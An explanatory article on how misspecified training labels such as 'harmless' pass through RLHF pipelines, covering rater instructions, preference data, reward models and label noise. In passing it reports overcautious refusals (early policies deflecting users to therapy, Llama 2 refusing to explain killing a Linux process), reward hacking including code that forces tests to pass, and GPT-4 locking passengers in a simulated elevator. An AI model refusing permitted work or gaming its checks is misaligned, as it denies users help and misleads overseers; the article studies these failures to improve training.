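# How Misspecified Objective Labels Propagate Through AI Training Pipelines

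## What an objective label is and the stages it passes through

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further to behave as they want, for example to answer questions correctly and to decline to help build a bomb. Nobody has found a way to write this goal as a formula that a computer can optimise, so developers use stand-ins, and the training software works only with those. Developers put the word "harmless" in a guideline, pay people to pick the better of two answers, run a test suite on a piece of code, or have a second model score the output.

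The *intended objective* is what the developers want the system to do, whether or not they have stated it correctly. An *objective label* is anything that stands for the intended objective inside the training pipeline (the steps that turn a raw model into a finished one). Principles, ratings, preferences, test results and scores can all be labels. A *misspecified label* repeatedly departs from the intended objective in the same direction.

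Each step passes labels to the next, but not the developers' intentions. This can cause *reference failure*, a working term for cases where a label at some stage of the pipeline refers to something other than what the developers meant by it. For example, a developer writes "harmless" to mean "will not help anyone do damage", but a few steps later "harmlessness" is a score that rises when the model refuses to talk. The literature calls this problem reward misspecification when it concerns the reward, interpretive ambiguity when it concerns the wording, and objective mismatch when it concerns the connections between steps.

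### "Harmless", step by step

The best-documented label is harmlessness, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covered in two long papers in 2022. Companies keep their preference data private, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on the subject, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues used human *raters* in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater is a person or a model that assigns labels by following written instructions. That December, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues still used humans to rate helpfulness but used a model to rate harmlessness.

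The first stage is the written principle, which reduces an intention to a few words. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues declined to define "harmless" and let their raters interpret it "as they see fit". For their December paper they wrote sixteen short principles, which they say they chose in an ad hoc way. One favors the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Anything the writers know but leave out is lost at this stage, especially how much usefulness a model should give up to be slightly more harmless. Anthropic's later *Claude's Constitution* is much longer. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) take more than seventy pages to explain their aims and the reasons for them, and they state that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". They still expect the text to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places.

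Then someone has to turn the principle into a task that a rater can do repeatedly. In the April project, raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the *more harmful* one. "Harmless" therefore entered the data as whichever reply the rater had not picked. Bai and colleagues later regretted this, because the model could learn from their data what to avoid but almost nothing about how to reply well to a harmful request, by explaining the problem and perhaps talking the person out of it.

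Instructions for a model rater can also leave out part of what their writers want. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a short *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a rater or model judge to apply. The judge considers whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice without modesty or care, then answers yes or no to whether it is "harmful". A curt "I can't answer that" is not harmful by any of these criteria, even though it doesn't answer the question.

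The raters' work produces preference pairs. A conversation with two candidate replies goes in, and what comes out is a record of which reply won. The reasons are gone. So is the strength of the preference: Anthropic's raters marked it on a scale, and Bai and colleagues threw out the weakest preferences and counted all the others as equal. Lambert points to a subtler loss, which is that the winning answer only beat the one beside it. Both may be bad. (The model rater of December did better on strength, since Bai and colleagues could keep the probability it gave to each option as a graded label. Those graded labels worked much better than plain zeros and ones.)

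Next, developers train a *reward model* on the pairs, a model that can give any answer a score, including answers no rater has ever seen. The scores connect to the raters' choices through a formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Here *r* is the score. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If one leads by a point, raters are expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so no particular score marks an answer as "harmless enough". A single score can also combine several objectives. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that one trained mainly on harmlessness did much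 worse than chance at judging helpfulness, so they trained on both kinds of data together. A high score then no longer showed whether it came from helpfulness or harmlessness.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model to produce outputs that score higher rewards. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a training task. A *grader* is any automatic procedure that scores an output, such as a test suite, a model applying a rubric, or a reward model. An *environment* is a task together with the tools, files and grader that developers use to train a model on it. In the simple environment for "harmless", the policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished reply as a whole, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each reply gets only one score, so the policy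 gets no indication of which sentence earned it.

Many early policies in the April project told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, since a flat refusal is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. They saw the weakness of reward models at high scores as a kind of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. A cruder example is a model writing code that recognises the tests and forces them to pass.

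*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs, which can come from a model. Developers differ on where they put this step; in the December work it came before RL. A model answered a harmful prompt, such as a request for help in hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then received a principle, criticised its answer, and rewrote it, repeating this process four times for each of 182,831 prompts. Each training example contained the original prompt and a rewritten answer, but not the principle or the criticism. Bai and colleagues noticed that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and a finished example doesn't show whether a good or bad criticism produced it. The practice has since grown. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude itself uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses, and that all of this can be used to train future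 versions.

Evaluation is the last stage of the round. For the December paper, people chatted with two models at once and repeatedly chose the better reply, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The instructions told people to prefer the less evasive of two similarly harmless replies, an instruction that the raters behind the older human preference data had never received. The harmlessness score of the model trained on that older data fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspected this was probably because the model was growing more evasive. The harmlessness charts in the two papers therefore show different measurements, and the researchers also warn that the ratings came from partly different workforces.

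### Three ways to go wrong, and two lookalikes

A label can be wrong because the developers misstated the objective. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. A model that follows this rule to the letter fails everyone for whom that advice is unhelpful.

Errors can also enter at a later stage, even when the label is sound. The Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, which *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) attributes to confusion with killing a living creature.

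A label's meaning can also change over time. Evasive replies counted as harmless when Anthropic collected its preference data but lost points when it ran its tests. Such a change is called *drift* when it happens gradually across raters, versions, uses or model generations.

In real cases, it is not always clear whether an objective was stated wrongly or misread. Anthropic's early raters rewarded canned refusals as "harmless", which they are. The instructions left out half of what the developers wanted, so it is fairer to say that the developers stated the objective wrongly than that the raters misread it. The distinction matters in practice because retraining the raters would not have fixed the problem.

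Random noise is different from misspecification. If five raters judge the same pair and each independently makes a mistake one time in five, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time, and adding raters lowers that rate further. But if all five believe that refusing is always the harmless choice, the majority will be wrong wherever that belief is wrong, and adding raters who share it will not help.

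In real data, it is hard to tell misspecified labels from noisy ones. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset, which the model had been trained on. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers. It agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs where the reward model favored the human's choice both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model favored the other answer both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes differs from the human one. That may be right, but careless labeling would produce much the same pattern, because two competent models will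 tend to agree with each other when a rater makes a mistake. *SEAL* itself attributes part of the disagreement to noisy, ambiguous entries.

*Goal misgeneralization* can also be mistaken for a misspecified label. It occurs when the labels are right but the model learns a different goal that happens to fit them. Suppose every harmful request in a training set is also rude, and every label is correct. A model that learns to refuse rude people gets a perfect score on that set, but will then help someone who politely asks how to poison a person. An audit of the labels would find no errors. One way to distinguish the two problems is to ask whether perfect labels on the same prompts would have prevented the failure. They should have if the label was misspecified, but in goal misgeneralization the labels were already correct, and only different prompts would have helped. Bai and colleagues made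 a similar distinction in passing in 2022, when they listed reward hacking and, as a separate danger, policies that fail to generalize beyond the situations they trained on.

### Objective mismatch: a short history

The steps of a pipeline can have different objectives, a problem that Lambert, Calandra and two colleagues called "objective mismatch" in a 2020 paper on model-based reinforcement learning. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then uses it to choose actions. Designers train the dynamics model to predict accurately, but they want the agent to do a task well. These targets differ because a model can be accurate in nearly every state and still be wrong in the few on which the task depends.

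In 2023 Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference pairs to train a reward model and then uses the reward model to train a policy. They observed that three parts of this procedure are "numerically decoupled", so each part can succeed by its own measure while the next one fails. Developers first fit the reward model to agree with recorded human choices. They then optimise the policy to raise the reward model's score. Finally, they evaluate the result with benchmarks and comparisons that neither earlier step used.

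Lambert and Calandra blame some habits of the field for the expectation that the stages would stay aligned. Engineers take a rising reward as proof that the model is improving, and use extra computing power to find "stable" runs where it keeps rising. Evaluations cover only part of what people use the models for. Developers also assume that a model which predicts human choices is suitable to optimise against, even though reward models agree with held-out human choices at most 60 to 75% of the time. Of the possible mismatches between stages, they consider the one between policy and evaluation the easiest to see and the smallest contributor, so the place where a problem shows up is a poor guide to where it began.

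Their position paper calls for measurements of how well reward and evaluation track each other but does not provide any. The April 2022 work by Bai and colleagues has some evidence on both sides. Human ratings of their policies did not match the reward model's predictions as training went on, but reward models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated on answers like those they had trained on. "Decoupled" is therefore best read as meaning that the parts may agree well on familiar data, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that they will agree on other data.

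Combining training steps only partly solves the problem. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, removes one place where mismatches can arise, but Lambert and Calandra point out that developers must still choose the preference data and the evaluations, with the same problems as before. Retraining the reward model on feedback from users allows repeated corrections, but it adds a second feedback loop that developers can get wrong. Lambert and Calandra also suggest that the mismatches may exist because human preferences have no formal objective at all. If so, better engineering can narrow the gaps between the steps, but developers will have no formula for human preferences to check those steps against.

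## How human and AI raters interpret a written objective

A written principle becomes a label when a rater applies it to a particular answer. Anthropic's early raters were left to interpret "harmless" for themselves, and they also had to guess whose opinion the company wanted. "Is this reply harmful?" can mean "Does it break our policy?", "Would it hurt someone?" or "Should a chatbot be able to say this?", and one person can honestly answer each differently.

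### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the roles behind these questions extension, evidence and authority.

A rater who acts as an *extension* of the developers gives the answer the developers would give if they had time to look at every case. Developers can overrule any rating they dislike, because it was a guess at their own view. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and treated 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing raters.

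A rater who serves as a source of *evidence* tells the developers something they don't already know. It may be about the world, such as whether a dose is dangerous, or about other people, such as whether a community would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's April 2022 project in this category. For that project, Bai and colleagues chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, did not screen them for agreement, and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd".

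Raters with *authority* decide the matter. Their verdict counts because of who they are: a fair sample of the public that the developers have agreed to follow, even when the developers think the verdict is mistaken. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that lets a developer choose which groups of people, in what proportions, determine what a classifier treats as toxic. (The developer still picks the jury, so the authority has limits.)

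The roles call for different ways of collecting labels:

| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the developers' answers, or raters with each other | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare raters with each other | Usually majority vote |
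| Evidence about people's views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Agreement is the wrong test | Keep the share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Agreement is the wrong test | Whatever is fair, often majority vote |

In a hypothetical example, a company uses the same raters to measure public opinion and to apply its own standard. A user asks how to fast for five days, and the model explains how, with a warning. The company considers this reply acceptable. It recruits 100 people at random so that it can say it asked the public, and 60 of them think the reply is harmful. But the company also tests its recruits against its own answers and drops those who disagree too often, which removes 30 people, all from the 60. Of the 70 people left, 30 answer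 "harmful", so the dataset records the reply as 43% harmful. This figure matches neither the company's own judgment nor the 60% of recruits who thought the reply was harmful. It is also weak evidence about medical danger, because the company did not look for people with medical knowledge.

Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because screening raters for agreement with the company destroys the independence that gave their votes weight. Extension and evidence usually conflict too. They are compatible if the developers want raters to track the facts or public opinion, but then the developers should recruit people who are good at that and stop testing them for agreement with the company. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict both because it is probably right and because the jury was selected fairly.

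Real projects often leave the rater's role unstated. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and prioritized the three differently in training and in evaluation. A rater can't tell from this whether to apply OpenAI's policy, personal judgment or the standards of some community. Raters will choose different standards, and the reward model then has to fit a single score to all of them. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but it is based on published descriptions of these projects. An experiment that changed only the stated role and measured agreement would be much stronger evidence.

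A company can also appear less responsible for what its model does by advertising that experts or the public made the decisions, while keeping most of the control itself.

### Ambiguity in the rule and in its application

Human raters who know their role still have to interpret the rule, and so do models. In constitutional AI, developers choose the principles, but the model judge learned what "ethical" or "polite" means from its pretraining text.

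*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares interpreting a written objective with the way courts read laws. Some ambiguity enters when people write the rules. A principle can be vague, like one that favors the response "less risky for humanity in the long run", or it can conflict with another, as "as helpful to the user as possible" regularly does with rules about safety. More ambiguity enters when someone applies a rule, even a well-written one. "Minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and a model may switch between these readings from one conversation to the next. Courts can narrow the choice with precedents and records of legislative debate, which a bare list of principles lacks. The long explanations in Anthropic's 2026 constitution partly fill that gap.

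He et al. give an example in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out under the same law, on the grounds that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

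To measure how common such differences are, He et al. turned 56 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution into rules of the form "Your response must ...". They asked five open models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85%.

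One dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement, and the rule is often irrelevant to everyday conversations. If a user asks for a synonym for "tired", it is unclear how a list of synonyms could indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One model may treat an irrelevant rule as satisfied while another treats it as broken. Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a principle applies, so some of this disagreement is probably about relevance rather than values, but it still makes the labels inconsistent.

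For finer comparisons He and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly a group splits:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here *P(y)* is the share of interpreters who reach verdict *y*. With yes-or-no verdicts, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. If one of twelve interpreters disagrees with the rest, *D* is about 0.41.

They then tried two remedies. One was to leave the rules unchanged and tell all five models to read them using one of twelve strategies adapted from legal practice, such as keeping to the literal words or following the rule's purpose. They tested this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, over 5,000 conversations. On every rule, models given no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most. The benefit varied by rule, with many strategies helping on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user but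 only a few helping on the one about humanity's benefit.

In the same experiments, all five models leaned toward broad interpretations on average, to different degrees, but most of them interpreted a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A developer who replaces one judge model with another can therefore change the labels without editing the principles.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger model judged each one under all twelve strategies, in effect playing twelve interpreters. Disagreement fell sharply on a separate set of 5,000 conversations:

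| Original: the response must ... | Revised: the response must ... | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
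| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The top three revisions each replace a duty with a prohibition. A cake recipe, for example, does nothing to oppose torture, but it obeys a rule against promoting it. Interpreters can easily agree that almost any ordinary answer obeys the new rule, partly because the new rule requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. nevertheless warn that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning, and that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's writers intended. Entropy, which measures ambiguity, would be zero if every interpreter misread a rule in the same way.

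### What raters do when the principles don't decide

Better wording can narrow the range of readings. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that it can't remove the need for judgment, because a general principle leaves open which facts of a case matter and how much weight the principle has against others. The raters' instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the rater's own judgment has to settle these questions, and the finished label doesn't show which one did.

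In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much discretion written principles leave to raters. For each pair of replies, they asked which reply better followed each principle, taken one at a time, with "neither" as a possible answer. A pair shows *consensus* if at least one principle favors a reply and no principle favors the other. It shows *conflict* if two principles favor different replies, so the rater has to rank the principles. For someone with a headache, for example, "take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "see a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. A pair shows *indifference* if no principle favors either reply, in which case the principles can't explain the rater's choice.

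The pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the 21 seed principles from Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic had offered these as starting suggestions when it invited the public to propose and vote on principles for a model. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference.

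Human raters went against the consensus among the principles in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in Anthropic's data. In the Peking data, they did so in 14.4% of such pairs when choosing the better reply overall and 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Anthropic's raters had never seen the 21 principles, and a rater who disagreed may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. A "consensus" can also mean only that a single model judged one principle to favor a reply and the other twenty to favor neither. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but Buyl and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's judgments also determined the consensus.

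Conflicts between principles are more informative, because they show which principles a rater puts first. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won and turned the results into a ranking, much as chess ratings come from match results. No principle won every time, but Anthropic's human raters put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty near the top, and being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech near the bottom, which suits a dataset about avoiding harm.

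The share of principle pairs that two raters rank in opposite orders then measures how much they differ. It is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for unrelated rankings, and 100% for reversed rankings. Reward models that the researchers trained on each dataset differed from that dataset's human raters by 14–21%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without further training, differed from the human raters by 35–37% on Anthropic's data and 22–25% on the Peking data. DeepSeek-V3 differed by 53% on one dataset and 16% on the other. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may rank the principles differently.

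Changing the question can change the labels as much as changing the rater does, so these numbers don't necessarily measure the distance between human and machine values. The human raters in the Peking dataset also said which reply was *safer*, and the priorities behind those answers differed by 32% from the priorities behind their overall choices. Each of the three commercial models differed from the overall choices by less than that.

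### Ratings without a stable preference behind them

All of this assumes that a rater has an opinion to record. Survey researchers have doubted that since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people, asked about the same policy months apart, gave answers with almost no correlation. They had no view but answered anyway, and such answers are called *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that some preference ratings are also non-attitudes, while others are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice, or mistakes about the task.

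Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 136 cases where one person had given similar items scores at least 15 points apart. The answers were the same in only 65 of these, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They inferred these causes from the content of the conversations, and they looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

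They also studied PluriHarms, in which about 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers judged that three pairs of prompts each made the same request in different words. About 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 out of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, but 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Everyone in the dataset had passed attention checks, so carelessness does not fully explain the differences. However, three pairs is a small sample, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

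Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They identified these raters using a different measure of consistency, which doesn't rely on repeated questions. They used three language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they calculated how much scores varied within a theme and divided this by how much that rater's scores varied across random groups of prompts. They classified the half of the raters with the higher ratios as inconsistent. Then they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, used a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless, and compared the majority verdicts of different rater pools.

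A serious weakness of this design is that it penalizes raters for making sensible distinctions within a theme. A rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a plan to stalk a neighbor 95 would be marked down because those scores vary so much. The "consistent" half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the other half makes the panel stricter. Prompts near the harm threshold will then cross it, whether the excluded raters were confused or simply lenient.

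The count is also unclear. The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) flip when only consistent raters vote, and 11 flip when only inconsistent raters vote. The two counts total 28, or just under 19% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. The safest conclusion is that the choice of raters can decide a label when only five people vote. The result does not show that nearly a fifth of harm labels are meaningless, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

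### Disagreement worth keeping

Filtering also carries a risk, because people disagree about harm for good reasons. Someone who has been stalked may see danger in a request that looks innocent to everyone else. Coyne argues that if raters are there to provide evidence about a range of harms, a developer who averages their answers discards that evidence. If they are there to represent the public, low agreement may just mean that the public is divided, and the label for a reply that 40% of people find offensive should record that percentage.

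Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They want developers to preserve disagreements between people who each hold a steady view, and to worry about people who contradict themselves. Repeating a question can distinguish disagreement from inconsistency. If Ana always calls a reply harmful and Ben always calls it harmless, they disagree. If Ana changes her answer each week, her rating is weak evidence of anything. In their data, age, politics, income and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. This is some reassurance that filtering out inconsistent raters would not mainly silence one group, though it doesn't remove the worry about lenient raters.

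Asking raters the same question repeatedly won't catch every problem. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can label consistently for months. Their disagreements will look like a clash of values, when in fact they are answering different questions. To discover this, someone has to ask the raters what they think the word means, or look for items on which whole groups of raters diverge.

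### Criteria drift

Raters can also change the standard while applying it. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic graders. The tool suggested criteria, had the user grade some outputs, and searched for graders that matched those grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they found unexpected failures, and reinterpreted existing ones after seeing what the model tended to produce. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them all beforehand.

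A study of nine people using one tool can't show how often this happens in large labeling projects, but later work gives reasons to expect it there. The constructed preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe are a short-term version of it. A person who builds a judgment from whatever is in view will judge differently after viewing something else. Razeghi reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of interpretation, arguing that readers understand each part of a text through their idea of the whole and revise that idea as they read on. On this view, a rater who has read a thousand conversations will have revised their idea of "harmless" a lot.

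This kind of drift can be an improvement. A rater who learns in the second week that flat refusals leave people in trouble should start marking them down. But if labels from both weeks go into one dataset under the same name, a refusal may win in the early pairs and lose in the later ones, and the reward model's training data won't show that developers would endorse the later standard. Consistency checks can make this worse if developers apply them mechanically, because a rater who has learned something will contradict earlier answers, just as a rater who never had a view would. Developers can tell the two apart only by asking for reasons or by checking whether the new answers remain stable.

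### Raters who stop judging

Some labels may involve no human judgment of the answer at all. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that contractors had used AI to do rating work for OpenAI, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two of them said that people had been removed from projects for using AI, and one said that colleagues used it "all the time". One document indicated that a single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Those who review other contractors' work are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation. The rules also prohibit them from using AI detectors, which are deemed unreliable, so they have to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and suspiciously fast work.

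A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't identify which company received those ratings. Nobody has published an estimate of how many labels come from either practice.

Raters who answer carelessly and raters who consult a chatbot would damage the data in different ways. Suppose that careful raters pick the better of two replies 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random instead, the better reply still gets 77% of the votes, and if that rater always picks the worse reply, it gets 72%. The majority would still favor the better reply when each pair gets many votes, but when each pair gets only one, the careless rater's choice becomes the label. Raters who consult a chatbot are harder to notice because their answers will tend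 to agree with one another, and many checks count agreement as a sign of quality. Developers would then pay for human judgment but get a model's reading of the principle, with all the tendencies that He and colleagues and Buyl and colleagues measured, in a dataset that lists the raters as human.

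## How labels become a reward signal

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two replies and a mark on the preferred one, whether the labeler judged carefully, guessed or copied a chatbot's answer. When developers fit a reward model to these records, some labeling errors mostly cancel out. Others become part of the score, and collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the reward model reproduce them more exactly.

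### From choices to scores

The formula that connects scores to choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which suits any contest between pairs, such as matches between sports teams. A short way to write it is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A lead of two points, for example, gives 88%.

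During training, each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the reward model's score, and the software adjusts the model to lower the total. The penalty is 0.13 if the recorded winner scores two points higher than the loser and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The gradient on the scores is also about seven times as large in the second case, so a wrong label on an obvious pair has an outsized influence.

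Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions about raters that this formula requires. Every reply has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever reply seems better. The difference between a rater's biases toward the two replies varies randomly around zero, following a specific bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the probabilities in the formula come entirely from differences between raters.

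Misspecified labels can violate the assumption that raters' errors are centered around zero. If some raters favor long replies and others favor short ones, their preferences cancel out and the fitted score reflects true value. If nearly all of them favor long replies, the preferences don't cancel out, and they become part of *r* because the formula has no separate term for them.

Sparse data makes this worse. Sun and colleagues compare reward modeling with a public chatbot ranking that used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each reply appears in only one comparison. A reward model can't average out the errors on a single reply, so it has to pool evidence from replies with similar features. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of similar pairs, but the model can't tell a mistake that correlates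 with a feature of the text from a real preference.

Sun and colleagues also argue that, to pick the best of several replies, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, not get the sizes of the gaps between their scores right. It is therefore useful to sort labeling errors by whether they change the gaps or the order.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose each label has the same chance ε of flipping, whatever the pair. The dataset then records A as the winner in two situations: the rater preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or the rater preferred B and the label flipped. If Δ is the true difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), the two add up to

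$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

If raters truly prefer A 80% of the time and one label in five flips, the dataset shows A winning 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. A is still ahead, but by less:

| True preference for A | Recorded preference (ε = 0.2) | True gap in score | Gap the data supports |
|---|---|---|---|
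| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The order holds for any ε below one half. At one half, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and above it the order reverses.

Noise still increases the number of labels needed to find out which reply raters prefer. For the same confidence, it takes nearly four times as many labels when 68% of them favor that reply as when 80% do. Noise also shrinks large gaps between replies proportionally more than small ones. With one label in five flipped, no reply can win more than 80% of the time, so a vastly better reply looks only somewhat better, and the data understates the difference between a bad reply and a disastrous one.

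Raters are more likely to mix up two long technical explanations than to mistake abuse for courtesy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats labeling as two stages, in which a rater forms a real preference and outside factors may then reverse it, and estimates the chance of reversal from features of the pair. When that chance is below one half, the correct label is still the more likely one for that pair. But if confident prose makes most raters miss a factual error, labels on the affected pairs are wrong more often than right. A single dataset can thus contain harmless noise on most pairs and misspecified labels on a few.

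Removing label noise can improve the trained policy. *RLTHF* (2025) identified the pairs on which a reward model favored the reply that the human had rejected. These made up 25% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, close to the 26% that Revel and colleagues found in their dataset, and 20% of a dataset of summaries. The study reversed these labels and used direct preference optimization to train policies on both versions of each dataset. The policy trained on Anthropic's original labels beat the starting model 51.0% of the time, and the policy trained on the version with reversed labels beat it 55.7% of the time. On summaries, the win rate rose less, from 59.4% to 60.2%.

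The gain suggests that many of the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions were mistakes. But reversing every such label also erases whatever the raters consistently wanted and the model failed to learn. The win rate would rise despite this loss if the judge comparing the outputs had the same preferences as the model.

### Systematic errors change the order

Now suppose raters unintentionally add half a point for every unit of length. One reply has quality 2 and length 1, so raters perceive it as worth 2.5. Another has quality 1.5 and length 3, so they perceive it as worth 3. On quality alone, raters would choose the better reply 62% of the time, but the bias lowers that to 38%.

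As the data grows, the fitted score approaches quality plus half of length. The reward model will also do well on new pairs from the same raters, because those labels contain the same bias. A policy can then gain one point of reward by writing two more units of text, which may be much easier than improving quality by one point.

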